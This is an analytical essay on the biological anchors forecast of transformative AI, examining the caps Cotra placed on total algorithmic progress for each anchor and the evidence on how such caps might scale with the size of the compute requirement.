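# Caps on Total Algorithmic Progress in the Biological Anchors Forecast of Transformative AI

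## How the biological anchors report turns computation into a date

The biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), forecasts the year in which a project could afford the computation to train transformative artificial intelligence. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on the risks of AI, and her draft strongly influenced how people in that field think about timing. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and the history of animal evolution as guides, and then projected when somebody could pay for it. In her model, better algorithms lower the requirement over time, but only up to a fixed total. This cap on algorithmic progress is larger for some of her six biological comparisons, or anchors, than for others.

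Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. TAI is hard to forecast because the definition does not specify what form the AI takes. Cotra therefore used a stand-in, a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work, and asked when one project could afford to train it. She granted that the resulting date could be too late, if a collection of specialised programs transformed the economy before any single model could, or too early, if the computation became affordable while the right training data and environments were still missing.

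The report measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, which Cotra estimates was more than any other training run of 2019. Her estimates for a transformative model start 5 OOM higher.

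### Model size and horizon length

Cotra adopted her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per synapse per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. She told Filan that human designs, such as cameras compared with eyes, tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts, but that a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

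That is the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, because the model has to work through a huge number of examples:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Cotra estimated the number of examples from theory and the record of existing networks as about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

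The middle term is the horizon length, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, explains it by comparing tasks of different lengths. A person needs a second to tell a cat from a dog, minutes to solve a logic puzzle, and months to write a scientific paper. A million attempts at writing a paper would take far more computation than a million attempts at telling a cat from a dog. But a long task need not have a long horizon. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write an essay one sentence at a time, without practising on whole essays.

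One of Cotra's examples shows how much this term affects the cost of training. Suppose that researchers want a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can, and that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size is enough, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Each training example is an hour of play. By the formula, training takes some 65 billion such hours, or about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. If one second of play were enough to judge a change to the model, the cost would have been about $55,000.

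Cotra began the project leaning towards a long horizon for a transformative model, closer to a year than to a second, and ended it very unsure. Her case for a long horizon rests on how efficiently the model would need to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She thought a model that transforms the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability in people over many generations, each months or years long, and it might take a comparable time to find out which of two similar models learns better. The horizon could be shorter because human judges can reward a good step at once, without waiting for the final outcome. Researchers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning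 and chain those together, and some skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

### The six anchors

The three neural network anchors differ only in horizon length. Each assumes a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has around 3e14 parameters, about as many as the network designs of 2020 would have at that scale. The short horizon runs from one subjective second to about 17 minutes. The medium horizon runs from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a midpoint of nearly nine hours, and the long horizon runs from 12 days to 32 years, with a midpoint of about one year.

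The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but reduces the parameter count to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that natural selection searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly, since no network in 2020 had a ratio of computation to parameters close to that one.

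The lifetime anchor does not use model size or horizon. It takes the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 1e24 FLOP, and adds roughly 3 OOM because the methods of 2020 learned much less efficiently than children. Cotra gave this anchor little credence. If it were right, a large company could have trained a transformative model with money it already had.

The evolution anchor is based on the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average population of 1e21 creatures, each with about the nervous system of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second), over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP. She believed researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations or a less noisy measure of fitness, but she did not lower the figure, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

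| Anchor | 2020 requirement (median, FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon network | 1e31 | 35% together with long horizon |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon network | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon network | 1e38 | 35% together with short horizon |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's subjective probabilities, as the research group Epoch AI reports them in a 2022 guide to the draft. They add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

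Each requirement in the table is the median of a wide probability distribution. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra chose a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, with a long tail towards higher numbers. She also cut the low end of every distribution. Nobody had built a transformative model with as much computation as AlphaStar used, so she set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, raising its median from 1e27 to 1e28, and about 10% of the short horizon anchor's. Combined, the anchors span about 22 OOM. Medians are much easier to follow through the arithmetic than whole distributions. If an anchor is right, there are even odds that a transformative model will be affordable by the date calculated from its median.

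### Three trends and their ceilings

None of the anchors was affordable in 2020. Three trends narrow the gap: computation gets cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation that training takes. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

(dollars a project will spend) × (FLOP per dollar) ≥ (2020 requirement) ÷ (gain from better algorithms since 2020)

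Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by 6 OOM, which would take about 50 years at that rate. Of all her numbers, she considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Rose Hadshar quotes this passage in a comparison, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, of Cotra's inputs with those of tournament forecasters. Cotra trusted the price trend to about 2040 and much less after that. She set the 6 OOM limit where the improvements she could foresee in silicon chips ran out, and did not consider it a physical limit. She would even have bet that prices would eventually fall further, perhaps through optical computing.

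Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra supported this limit by citing megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. According to Epoch AI, the projection begins in 2025 because she expected spending to grow rapidly before that year and more slowly after it.

The price of computation halves twice between 2020 and 2025, so a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP and the first billion-dollar run gets 4e26 FLOP. The amount a project can afford then grows tenfold roughly every 3.7 years, passing the short horizon median of 1e31 FLOP in about 2041, even without better algorithms. Spending reaches its ceiling at nearly the same time, assuming a US economy of about $21 trillion in 2020 that grows 3% a year. After that, budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, and a tenfold increase in affordable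 computation takes more than seven years. By 2100, long after hardware has reached its own ceiling, a project could afford about 1e36 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the long horizon median and a hundred-thousandth of the evolution median. Reaching either of those medians this century would therefore require better algorithms.

Cotra also capped algorithmic progress, but she set a separate cap for each of the six anchors, from about 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor to about 5 for the evolution anchor. She used the same caps on FLOP per dollar and on spending for all six, because neither hardware prices nor the size of the largest economy depends on which anchor is correct. The assumed pace of algorithmic progress also varies by anchor, with the computation requirement halving every two to three and a half years.

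### The forecast

With these inputs combined, the model gave a probability of about 8% that the computation for TAI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, according to Epoch AI. When she shared the report for comment in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

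Cotra soon revised these dates, moving her median to 2040 in August 2022, as Hadshar records. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. It finds that Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, and attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved much faster than she had assumed.

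## What the caps are and how they work in the model

Cotra gave each anchor a cap on total algorithmic progress from 2020 onward and a halving time, which is the number of years better algorithms take to cut the training requirement by half. She allowed more total progress for anchors with higher requirements, reasoning that a harder problem leaves more to improve.

| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Cap (OOM) | 2100 median (FLOP) |
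|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 | 2 | 1e26 |
| Short horizon network | 1e31 | 3 | 2 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 | 3 | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon network | 3e34 | 2 | 3 | 3e31 |
| Long horizon network | 1e38 | 2 | 4 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 | 5 | 1e36 |

Each anchor's 2100 median is its floor, which is the 2020 median reduced by the cap. The short horizon medians, 1e31 and 3e29, do not quite fit, since they are only about 1.5 OOM apart, probably because of rounding. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He puts the centre of the neural network distributions at about 1e30 FLOP times the horizon in seconds. For a horizon of half a minute, near the middle of the short range, that gives 3e31, which is 2 OOM above 3e29. Shah also says the caps range from 1 to 5 OOM, although Cotra's own list has none below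 2.

Cotra puts most of the probability on anchors with small caps. In a reply on the same page, she gave the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%. Her full set of weights makes the average cap about 3 OOM, a thousandfold reduction spread over the rest of the century.

### Pace and total room

Write h for the halving time in years and C for the cap in OOM. The requirement in year t is then

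requirement in year t = (2020 requirement) ÷ (the smaller of 2^((t − 2020)/h) and 10^C)

The medium horizon anchor starts at 3e34 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years. By 2030, five halvings have cut the requirement by a factor of 32, to about 9e32. Ten halvings by 2040 would cut it by a factor of 1,024, but the cap is 1,000, so the requirement stops falling at 3e31. Without the cap, it would fall to about 3e28 by 2060.

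A tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings, so with a halving time of h years, progress reaches a cap of C orders of magnitude after C × 3.32 × h years. The table gives the year in which progress reaches each cap, and the total progress the same halving time would produce by 2100 without a cap.

| Anchor | Years until the cap runs out | Year | Reduction by 2100 without a cap (OOM) | Requirement in 2100 without a cap (FLOP) |
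|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 23 | 2043 | 7 | 1e21 |
| Short horizon network | 20 | 2040 | 8 | 1e23 |
| Genome | 30 | 2050 | 8 | 3e25 |
| Medium horizon network | 20 | 2040 | 12 | 3e22 |
| Long horizon network | 27 | 2047 | 12 | 1e26 |
| Evolution | 33 | 2053 | 12 | 1e29 |

The model reaches all six caps between about 2040 and 2053. The dates are close together because the anchors with the most room for algorithmic progress also improve fastest. After 2053, better algorithms contribute nothing under any anchor, and for the remaining 47 years of the forecast only cheaper hardware and larger budgets can close the gap between required and affordable compute. These dates could be slightly early, because *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) describes the halving time in Cotra's spreadsheet as an input for 2025 to 2100. If no progress counts before 2025, the model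 reaches every cap five years later.

The medium horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, loses the most to its cap. Its halving time would otherwise produce 12 OOM of algorithmic progress, and the cap removes 9 of them. The evolution anchor has the largest cap and loses 7 OOM.

These halving times made some limit necessary. Without one, the lifetime requirement would fall to roughly an eightieth of the computation that trained AlphaStar by the end of the century. The medium horizon requirement would fall below the short horizon requirement in about 2089, because it halves every two years and the short horizon requirement halves every three. That makes little sense, since the two anchors differ only in horizon length. The caps stop the requirements from falling long before they would cross. However, caps several OOM larger would also prevent the crossing, so this problem does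 not determine how large the caps should be.

Changing the halving time changes when progress reaches a cap, but not the floor. A test by Hadshar illustrates how little the pace can matter after that point. She put forecasts from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition to halve every 1.6 years. Hadshar ran the model with that figure and then with 2.7 years, to allow for slower progress on more general tasks, and the results hardly changed. The superforecasters also expected much slower growth in hardware and spending, which put the median date for TAI at around 2090. If Cotra's caps stayed in the spreadsheet, progress would have reached even the largest cap by about 2065 at the slower pace, so the two runs would have had identical requirements for decades before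 the median date.

### A levelling curve and a fixed ceiling

The formula above simplifies the model by stopping progress abruptly. According to Shah's summary, Cotra usually modelled such trends as "logistic curves in log space", in which the requirement falls at a constant rate at first, then more and more slowly as the total reduction approaches its maximum. The years in the table show when progress would reach the cap if it continued at a constant rate until then.

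A logistic curve differs only modestly from the simple formula. If the medium horizon requirement started out halving every two years and then followed the upper half of a logistic curve towards a total reduction of 3 OOM, it would fall by about 2.3 OOM by 2040 and 2.9 OOM by 2060. The gap is widest in 2040, when the logistic curve gives a requirement about five times higher than the simple formula does. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement itself, and after 2060 the two are nearly the same.

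Whether the curve levels off at all matters more. Shah's summary lists the ceilings among the reasons TAI could come earlier than the model predicts, since progress is more likely to slow than to stop. Even if requirements halved only once every ten years after 2050, they would all fall by another 1.5 OOM by 2100, which is most of the total reduction the model allows for the lifetime and short horizon anchors.

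Each anchor's cap is also a single number, whereas its 2020 requirement is a wide probability distribution. Better algorithms lower every point of that distribution by the same factor, so the cap depends on the anchor and not on the requirement. Suppose that training TAI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e34 FLOP. That value lies in the upper part of the short horizon distribution and near the middle of the medium horizon distribution. Better algorithms can lower it to 1e32 under the short horizon anchor and to 1e31 under the medium horizon anchor.

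A commenter on the draft, abergal, suggested replacing the fixed numbers with a broad distribution, because several independent processes might each hold progress back. Cotra agreed that a proper model would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress and that the uncertainty would be "pretty wide". She ranked this among the most important directions for further research, alongside horizon length and model size.

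### How Cotra set the pace

Cotra's main evidence on the pace of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much computation it took to train a series of image classifiers to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. To match it, a classifier had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached that level with 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data and half as much computation for each pass. Across the series, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

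The figure depends on how one measures it. Hernandez and Brown often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 just by adjusting the schedule on which the networks' learning slows down during training. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training it when it was within half a percent of its final accuracy, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the computation needed to match a given system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

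They also examined commercial software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem common in planning and scheduling. On fixed hardware, the time needed to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months for 21 years. The set came from the head of a company that sells such software, who had an incentive to show large gains.

Cotra's other source was an older and broader survey, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). It covered logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, the games of chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps that made progress fairly smooth. Cotra did not study the survey in detail, because it largely predated the deep learning boom and its results were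 hard to convert into halving times. She relied on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the results and considered them consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months.

Grace's own figures vary more than that. In satisfiability competitions, solver performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, which means doubling every 5 to 14 years. Grace also warned that the published record favours problems where progress has been fast, and that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress people care about.

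Cotra shared this worry and lengthened the halving times. Researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark such as ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet competed. They could not do this for the cost of a transformative model that did not yet exist, so that cost could fall only as a by-product of work on other systems. Halving it might also require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust, and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction.

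Cotra did not state the size of the adjustment. Hadshar estimates it at a factor of about 1.7, by comparing an assumed unadjusted figure of 14 months with Cotra's fastest halving time of two years. Relative to the 16-month figure from image recognition, the adjustment is a factor of 1.5 for the medium horizon, long horizon and evolution anchors, 2.25 for the short horizon and genome anchors, and 2.6 for the lifetime anchor. The problems with narrow benchmarks apply equally to all six anchors, so they cannot explain this variation. Like the caps, the variation reflects Cotra's view that further progress would be harder if the requirement were already low.

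The evidence on the pace of algorithmic progress shows no limit on the total. At one halving every 13 months, the 21-year record for mixed integer programming amounts to a nearly 700,000-fold gain, or 5.8 OOM. This is more than Cotra's largest cap, and that progress took less time than reaching any of her caps would, except the short and medium horizon ones. It is an extreme case, since Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with more measured progress over the period. But image recognition is not extreme by their account, and its 44-fold gain amounts to 1.6 OOM in seven years. Another gain of that size would nearly use up the 2 OOM allowed under the lifetime and short horizon anchors.

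Hernandez and Brown give a reason to expect progress to slow. They thought growing investment had probably been important in keeping up the pace, and private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Investment cannot keep growing nearly sixfold every six years for the rest of the century. But this kind of slowdown would depend on budgets and the number of researchers, not on total progress reaching a particular level such as 2 or 3 OOM.

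In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. She started from measurements when estimating the halving times, but based the caps only on the argument that harder problems leave more room for improvement. That argument implies an order for the anchors' caps, but not a specific value for any of them.

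### Incremental progress and breakthroughs

Cotra distinguished incremental progress in network designs and learning methods from breakthroughs, which she defined as advances that take the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". She used the image recognition data to estimate only incremental progress, and the caps appear to cover only that kind. If a method would need 1e50 FLOP, a reduction of 5 OOM would leave 1e45, which is still ten thousand times the evolution anchor's 2020 median.

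Cotra considers breakthroughs when interpreting the forecast. One reason for an earlier date, according to Shah's summary, is that researchers might find a cheaper route to TAI than training one very large model. They will have had little time to find one by the early years of the forecast and much more by the later years, so the model's probabilities are probably too high at first and too low later. Cotra guessed that the reasons for earlier and later dates roughly cancelled out near the median.

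It is hard to say where incremental progress ends. Hernandez and Brown discuss DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, and AlphaGo, which later mastered the board game Go. They guess that simply scaling up DQN to play Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. A gain like that would use up the medium horizon anchor's whole cap by itself if it counts as incremental, but the cap does not apply if it counts as a breakthrough.

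The same example weakens Cotra's case for longer halving times. She expected slower progress on a transformative model because nobody had built one yet. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears, when new ideas make an impossible computation feasible. They think their 44-fold figure could be a large underestimate for this reason. Their factor of 1,000 is a guess. Researchers rarely measure such gains because someone would have to pay to train the older system at the enormous scale it needs, so the records Cotra took her halving times from leave them out.

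## Why the cap grows with the size of the requirement

Cotra gave her reason for varying the caps in a single sentence, which Hadshar quotes in a footnote. If the 2020 requirement is already very low, as it is under the lifetime anchor, further savings should be hard to find, and there should be "not as much room" for them. Limited room restricts how much algorithms can still save in total, which supports the smaller caps, while the difficulty of finding savings affects how quickly they can save it, which supports the longer halving times. Either claim could be true without the other, since a technology can improve quickly right up to its limit or slowly while still far from it.

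Cotra did not spell out the steps from a low requirement to a small cap. A reconstruction of the argument needs three premises:

1. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed to train TAI only by a finite factor.
2. Each anchor is a claim about how hard TAI is, so a forecaster should choose its cap as if that claim were true.
3. If the 2020 requirement is low, the algorithms of 2020 are already close to the best achievable.

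Together they imply a smaller cap for an anchor with a low requirement.

The claim that savings are finite is hard to dispute. A model cannot learn without doing some computation, so any fixed task requires some minimum amount of training. But this is equally consistent with a cap of 2 OOM and a cap of 20 OOM.

Choosing each cap as if its anchor were true is also reasonable, because the model makes a separate forecast for each anchor and then combines them by weight. The evolution anchor's cap should therefore reflect how far algorithms could improve if training TAI with 2020 methods took 1e41 FLOP, however unlikely that may be. But a 2020 requirement depends on both the task and the algorithms, so it does not show how hard the task is. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains the lifetime anchor as the hypothesis that machine learning designs are roughly as efficient as human learning,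 which is a claim about algorithms. Cotra recognised a related ambiguity when she discussed the draft with readers. If a brain-sized model needed very few parameters, its requirement would fall in the lifetime anchor's range, and if it needed very many, in the evolution anchor's range. It is then unclear what it means for one particular anchor to be right.

The weakest premise is that a low requirement means algorithms are near their limit. It could also mean that TAI is an easy task that 2020 algorithms handle badly. If the best possible method needed only 1e20 FLOP, the lifetime anchor's requirement of 1e28 FLOP would be 8 OOM above the minimum, and that anchor would have more room for improvement than Cotra allows for the evolution anchor. Ruling this out requires independent evidence about the minimum computation needed, and the human brain is the obvious source. Without such evidence,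 the argument supports only the claim that a lower 2020 requirement is probably closer to the minimum, whatever that is.

### Between a uniform cap and a common floor

Two simple rules mark the extremes for how much the cap should grow with the requirement, and Cotra uses neither. A forecaster could give every anchor the same cap, on the view that algorithms will improve by a certain factor whatever the task. Or the forecaster could assume that TAI has the same floor under every anchor and make each cap just large enough to reach that floor. The table uses a uniform cap of 3 OOM, about the average of Cotra's caps under her weights, and a common floor of 1e26 FLOP, her floor for the lifetime anchor.

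| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | Cotra's cap (OOM) | Floor with a uniform cap of 3 OOM (FLOP) | Cap with a common floor of 1e26 FLOP (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2 | 1e25 | 2 |
| Short horizon network | 1e31 | 2 | 1e28 | 5 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 | 3e30 | 7.5 |
| Medium horizon network | 3e34 | 3 | 3e31 | 8.5 |
| Long horizon network | 1e38 | 4 | 1e35 | 12 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 5 | 1e38 | 15 |

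A uniform cap leaves the lifetime and evolution anchors 13 OOM apart, the same as before. With a common floor, the cap grows one for one with the requirement, and the evolution cap is 15 OOM instead of 5. Changing the floor would move every cap by the same amount, so the evolution cap would still be 13 OOM larger than the lifetime cap. Cotra's caps grow by 3 OOM over those 13, or about 0.23 OOM per OOM of requirement. Her floors are therefore still 10 OOM apart, which makes her rule much closer to a uniform cap than to a common floor.

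Cotra's stated reason is that a low requirement leaves less room for progress. If the lifetime cap is 2 OOM, any evolution cap above 2 OOM fits that reason. An evolution cap above 15 OOM would be strange, because the anchor with the highest compute requirement in 2020 would end up with the lowest. Her reason doesn't favour 5 OOM over any other value between 2 and 15.

### A hard task or wasteful algorithms

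Each extreme rule depends on a confident belief about why a requirement is high. A uniform cap implies that the algorithms of 2020 are equally wasteful under every anchor, so a high requirement means that TAI is a hard task. If there is a common floor instead, TAI is equally hard under every anchor, and a high requirement is the result of wasteful algorithms. Someone unsure which explanation is right should attribute part of a high requirement to each. The caps will then grow with the requirement, but by less than one for one.

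A little probability theory makes this more exact. Let R be the 2020 requirement in OOM, so that R is 28 for the lifetime anchor. Let F be the least computation that any algorithm could manage, also in OOM, and let W be the waste in the algorithms of 2020:

R = F + W

W is then the room for improvement, which the cap is supposed to represent. Suppose a forecaster starts out with independent, bell-shaped uncertainty about F and W. For each additional OOM of R, the forecaster's best estimate of W rises by

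variance of W ÷ (variance of F + variance of W)

This ratio ranges from 0, when the forecaster already knows the waste and the cap is uniform, to 1, when the forecaster already knows the least possible requirement and there is a common floor. Cotra's 0.23 would suit a forecaster whose uncertainty about the waste is a little over half as wide as their uncertainty about the least possible requirement.

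Cotra did not derive her caps this way, and the assumptions could be wrong. Algorithms might be more wasteful on harder tasks, perhaps because researchers have had less practice with them, in which case the caps should grow faster. Still, this is probably the strongest argument for an intermediate rule, and it depends only on both explanations for a high requirement being plausible.

The same calculation shows roughly how uncertain each cap should be. If the standard deviation of R is 5 OOM and the ratio is 0.23, the waste would still have a standard deviation of about 2 OOM for someone who knew R exactly. Under those assumptions, an evolution cap of 5 OOM is better read as a range from 3 to 7. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra used single guesses for algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending, so the final forecast leaves out her uncertainty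 about them. This is a particular problem for the caps. An intermediate cap is partly an average of two cases, one where the task is hard and there is little room for algorithmic progress, and one where the algorithms are wasteful and there is a lot of room. It may be far off in both.

### Savings at small and large scales

The best published evidence that larger requirements leave more room for algorithmic progress came five years after Cotra's draft. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured how much individual innovations reduced the computation needed by a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Most reduced it by less than a factor of 2, and all of them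 together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach modest performance, and 29 times as much to reach better performance. They extrapolated these results far beyond the sizes they had trained, included other innovations, and estimated a total reduction in computation of about 20-fold for a training run of 1e16 FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3e22 FLOP. The second figure is sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied.

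The savings are 1.3 and 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), for training runs that differ by about 6 OOM of computation. The saving therefore grew by about 0.36 OOM for each OOM of computation, somewhat faster than Cotra's caps do. At that rate, her lifetime cap of 2 OOM would imply an evolution cap of 6.7 OOM.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) plots capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training computation. An innovation that raises the whole line reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale, as a uniform cap would require, while one that makes the line steeper saves a larger factor at larger scales. For savings to grow as fast as Cotra's caps, the line would have to become about 30% steeper. The paper assumes in its main estimates that progress only raises the line, and leaves the steeper line for future work.

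However, Cotra's caps start from the algorithms of 2020, when the Transformer was already three years old, and the switch to Transformers accounts for most of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues found. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input, needs about half as much computation as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. One later change does save more at large scales. In 2022, researchers corrected the way developers divided computation between larger models and more training data, which saved a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP. Someone starting from 2020 could take these results as support for nearly uniform caps, unless researchers find another design whose savings grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may well depend on finding one.

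Even the growth before 2020 may not reflect how much room there was for savings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If so, savings appeared at large scales because researchers were looking for them there. Under the lifetime anchor, much smaller training runs would be enough for TAI, so researchers would have good reason to look for savings at that scale.

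The same paper describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computation to make use of them. However good the algorithms become, capability cannot exceed the square of the training computation. The computation needed for a given capability can therefore fall no further than its square root, in suitable units, so the cap grows by half an OOM for each OOM of requirement. With a lifetime cap of 2 OOM, the evolution cap would be 8.5 OOM. Evidence and theory thus suggest several growth rates between 0 and 1 and give no strong reason to choose 0.23.

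### Waste in evolution

A rule based only on size also does not account for the different reasons Cotra's requirements are high. The evolution anchor is high because it counts the activity of every nervous system during a blind search by random mutation and natural selection. Dividing 1e41 FLOP by the human genome's 7.5e8 bytes gives more than 1e31 FLOP for each bit. If algorithms improved by the full 5 OOM, each bit would still require more than a thousand times as much computation as AlphaStar's entire training.

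Cotra left some of this waste in her estimate on purpose, so any savings from smaller populations or less noisy measures of fitness count toward the 5 OOM cap. If the search took no longer, reducing the average population from 1e21 creatures to 1e16 would use up the whole cap and leave no room for any other improvement. The search probably would take longer, since useful mutations appear sooner in a large population, but 1e16 is still a vast population.

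Cotra's genome anchor gives a rough idea of how much compute a better search might save. Epoch AI notes that this anchor also treats training as a search like evolution, but assumes that researchers can search far more efficiently by using gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter to improve the result. The genome median, 3e33 FLOP, is 7.5 OOM below the evolution median. That difference alone is larger than the evolution cap, and Cotra allows the genome anchor another 3 OOM of progress after 2020. By this comparison, the evolution anchor's requirement could fall by more than 10 OOM.

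One could reply that researchers already had gradients in 2020, so if TAI would still take 1e41 FLOP, gradients must not help much with this search, and the savings assumed for the genome anchor are not available. Perhaps useful feedback on general intelligence is so rare that no method can do much better than natural selection, in which case even 5 OOM might be too high. But the methods of 2020 might instead fail for a reason that researchers later discover and fix, and then a saving of 10 OOM would not be surprising. The evolution anchor is compatible with both possibilities, so assuming it is true does not determine how large its cap should be.

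In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated upper bounds on the computation evolution could have used, based on the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They obtained 6e40 FLOP by converting energy into computation at the human brain's rate, and 2e40 at the whole body's rate. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP. However, a bound on evolution's computation does not limit how much a better search would need.

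Ahuja and Schmidt first hoped to expand on Nuño Sempere's criticism about the compute needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolve, but made little progress. This compute affects the cap as well as the requirement. Better learning algorithms could shorten the simulation, but they would not reduce the compute needed for each simulated second of the environment. If the environment uses most of the compute, total savings could be much smaller than improvements in learning would suggest.

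### Waste in long-horizon training

The median long horizon requirement is 7 orders of magnitude above the median short horizon requirement, almost entirely because each training example takes about a year of experience instead of about half a minute. The share of this gap that better algorithms could remove depends on why long tasks need so much training.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied the effect of the horizon and discussed what their results meant for Cotra's forecast. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions. One of their programs labelled images of handwritten digits and received an immediate reward for each correct label. They lengthened the horizon artificially by having the training method give credit for each reward to earlier labels too, even though those labels had nothing to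 do with it. For a horizon of h steps, the noise in each update to the network is approximately

A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

where A is noise from the task itself and B reflects noise from giving credit to the wrong actions. When h is 1, the second term is zero. When h is large, the second term dominates, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to h. In experiments with horizons from 1 to 256 steps, the number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less well at short horizons.

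All the extra training in this experiment was waste, because the right setting would have removed the need for it. Training on real tasks is harder to improve. If the result of a business decision takes a year to appear, no setting will make it arrive sooner. A better method might still make it possible to link decisions to their results, and so to learn from fewer examples. Hilton and colleagues also assumed that each step is independent of the one before, which is not true of most tasks. They identified a source of waste in long-horizon training, but their results don't show how much waste there is when the horizon is a year.

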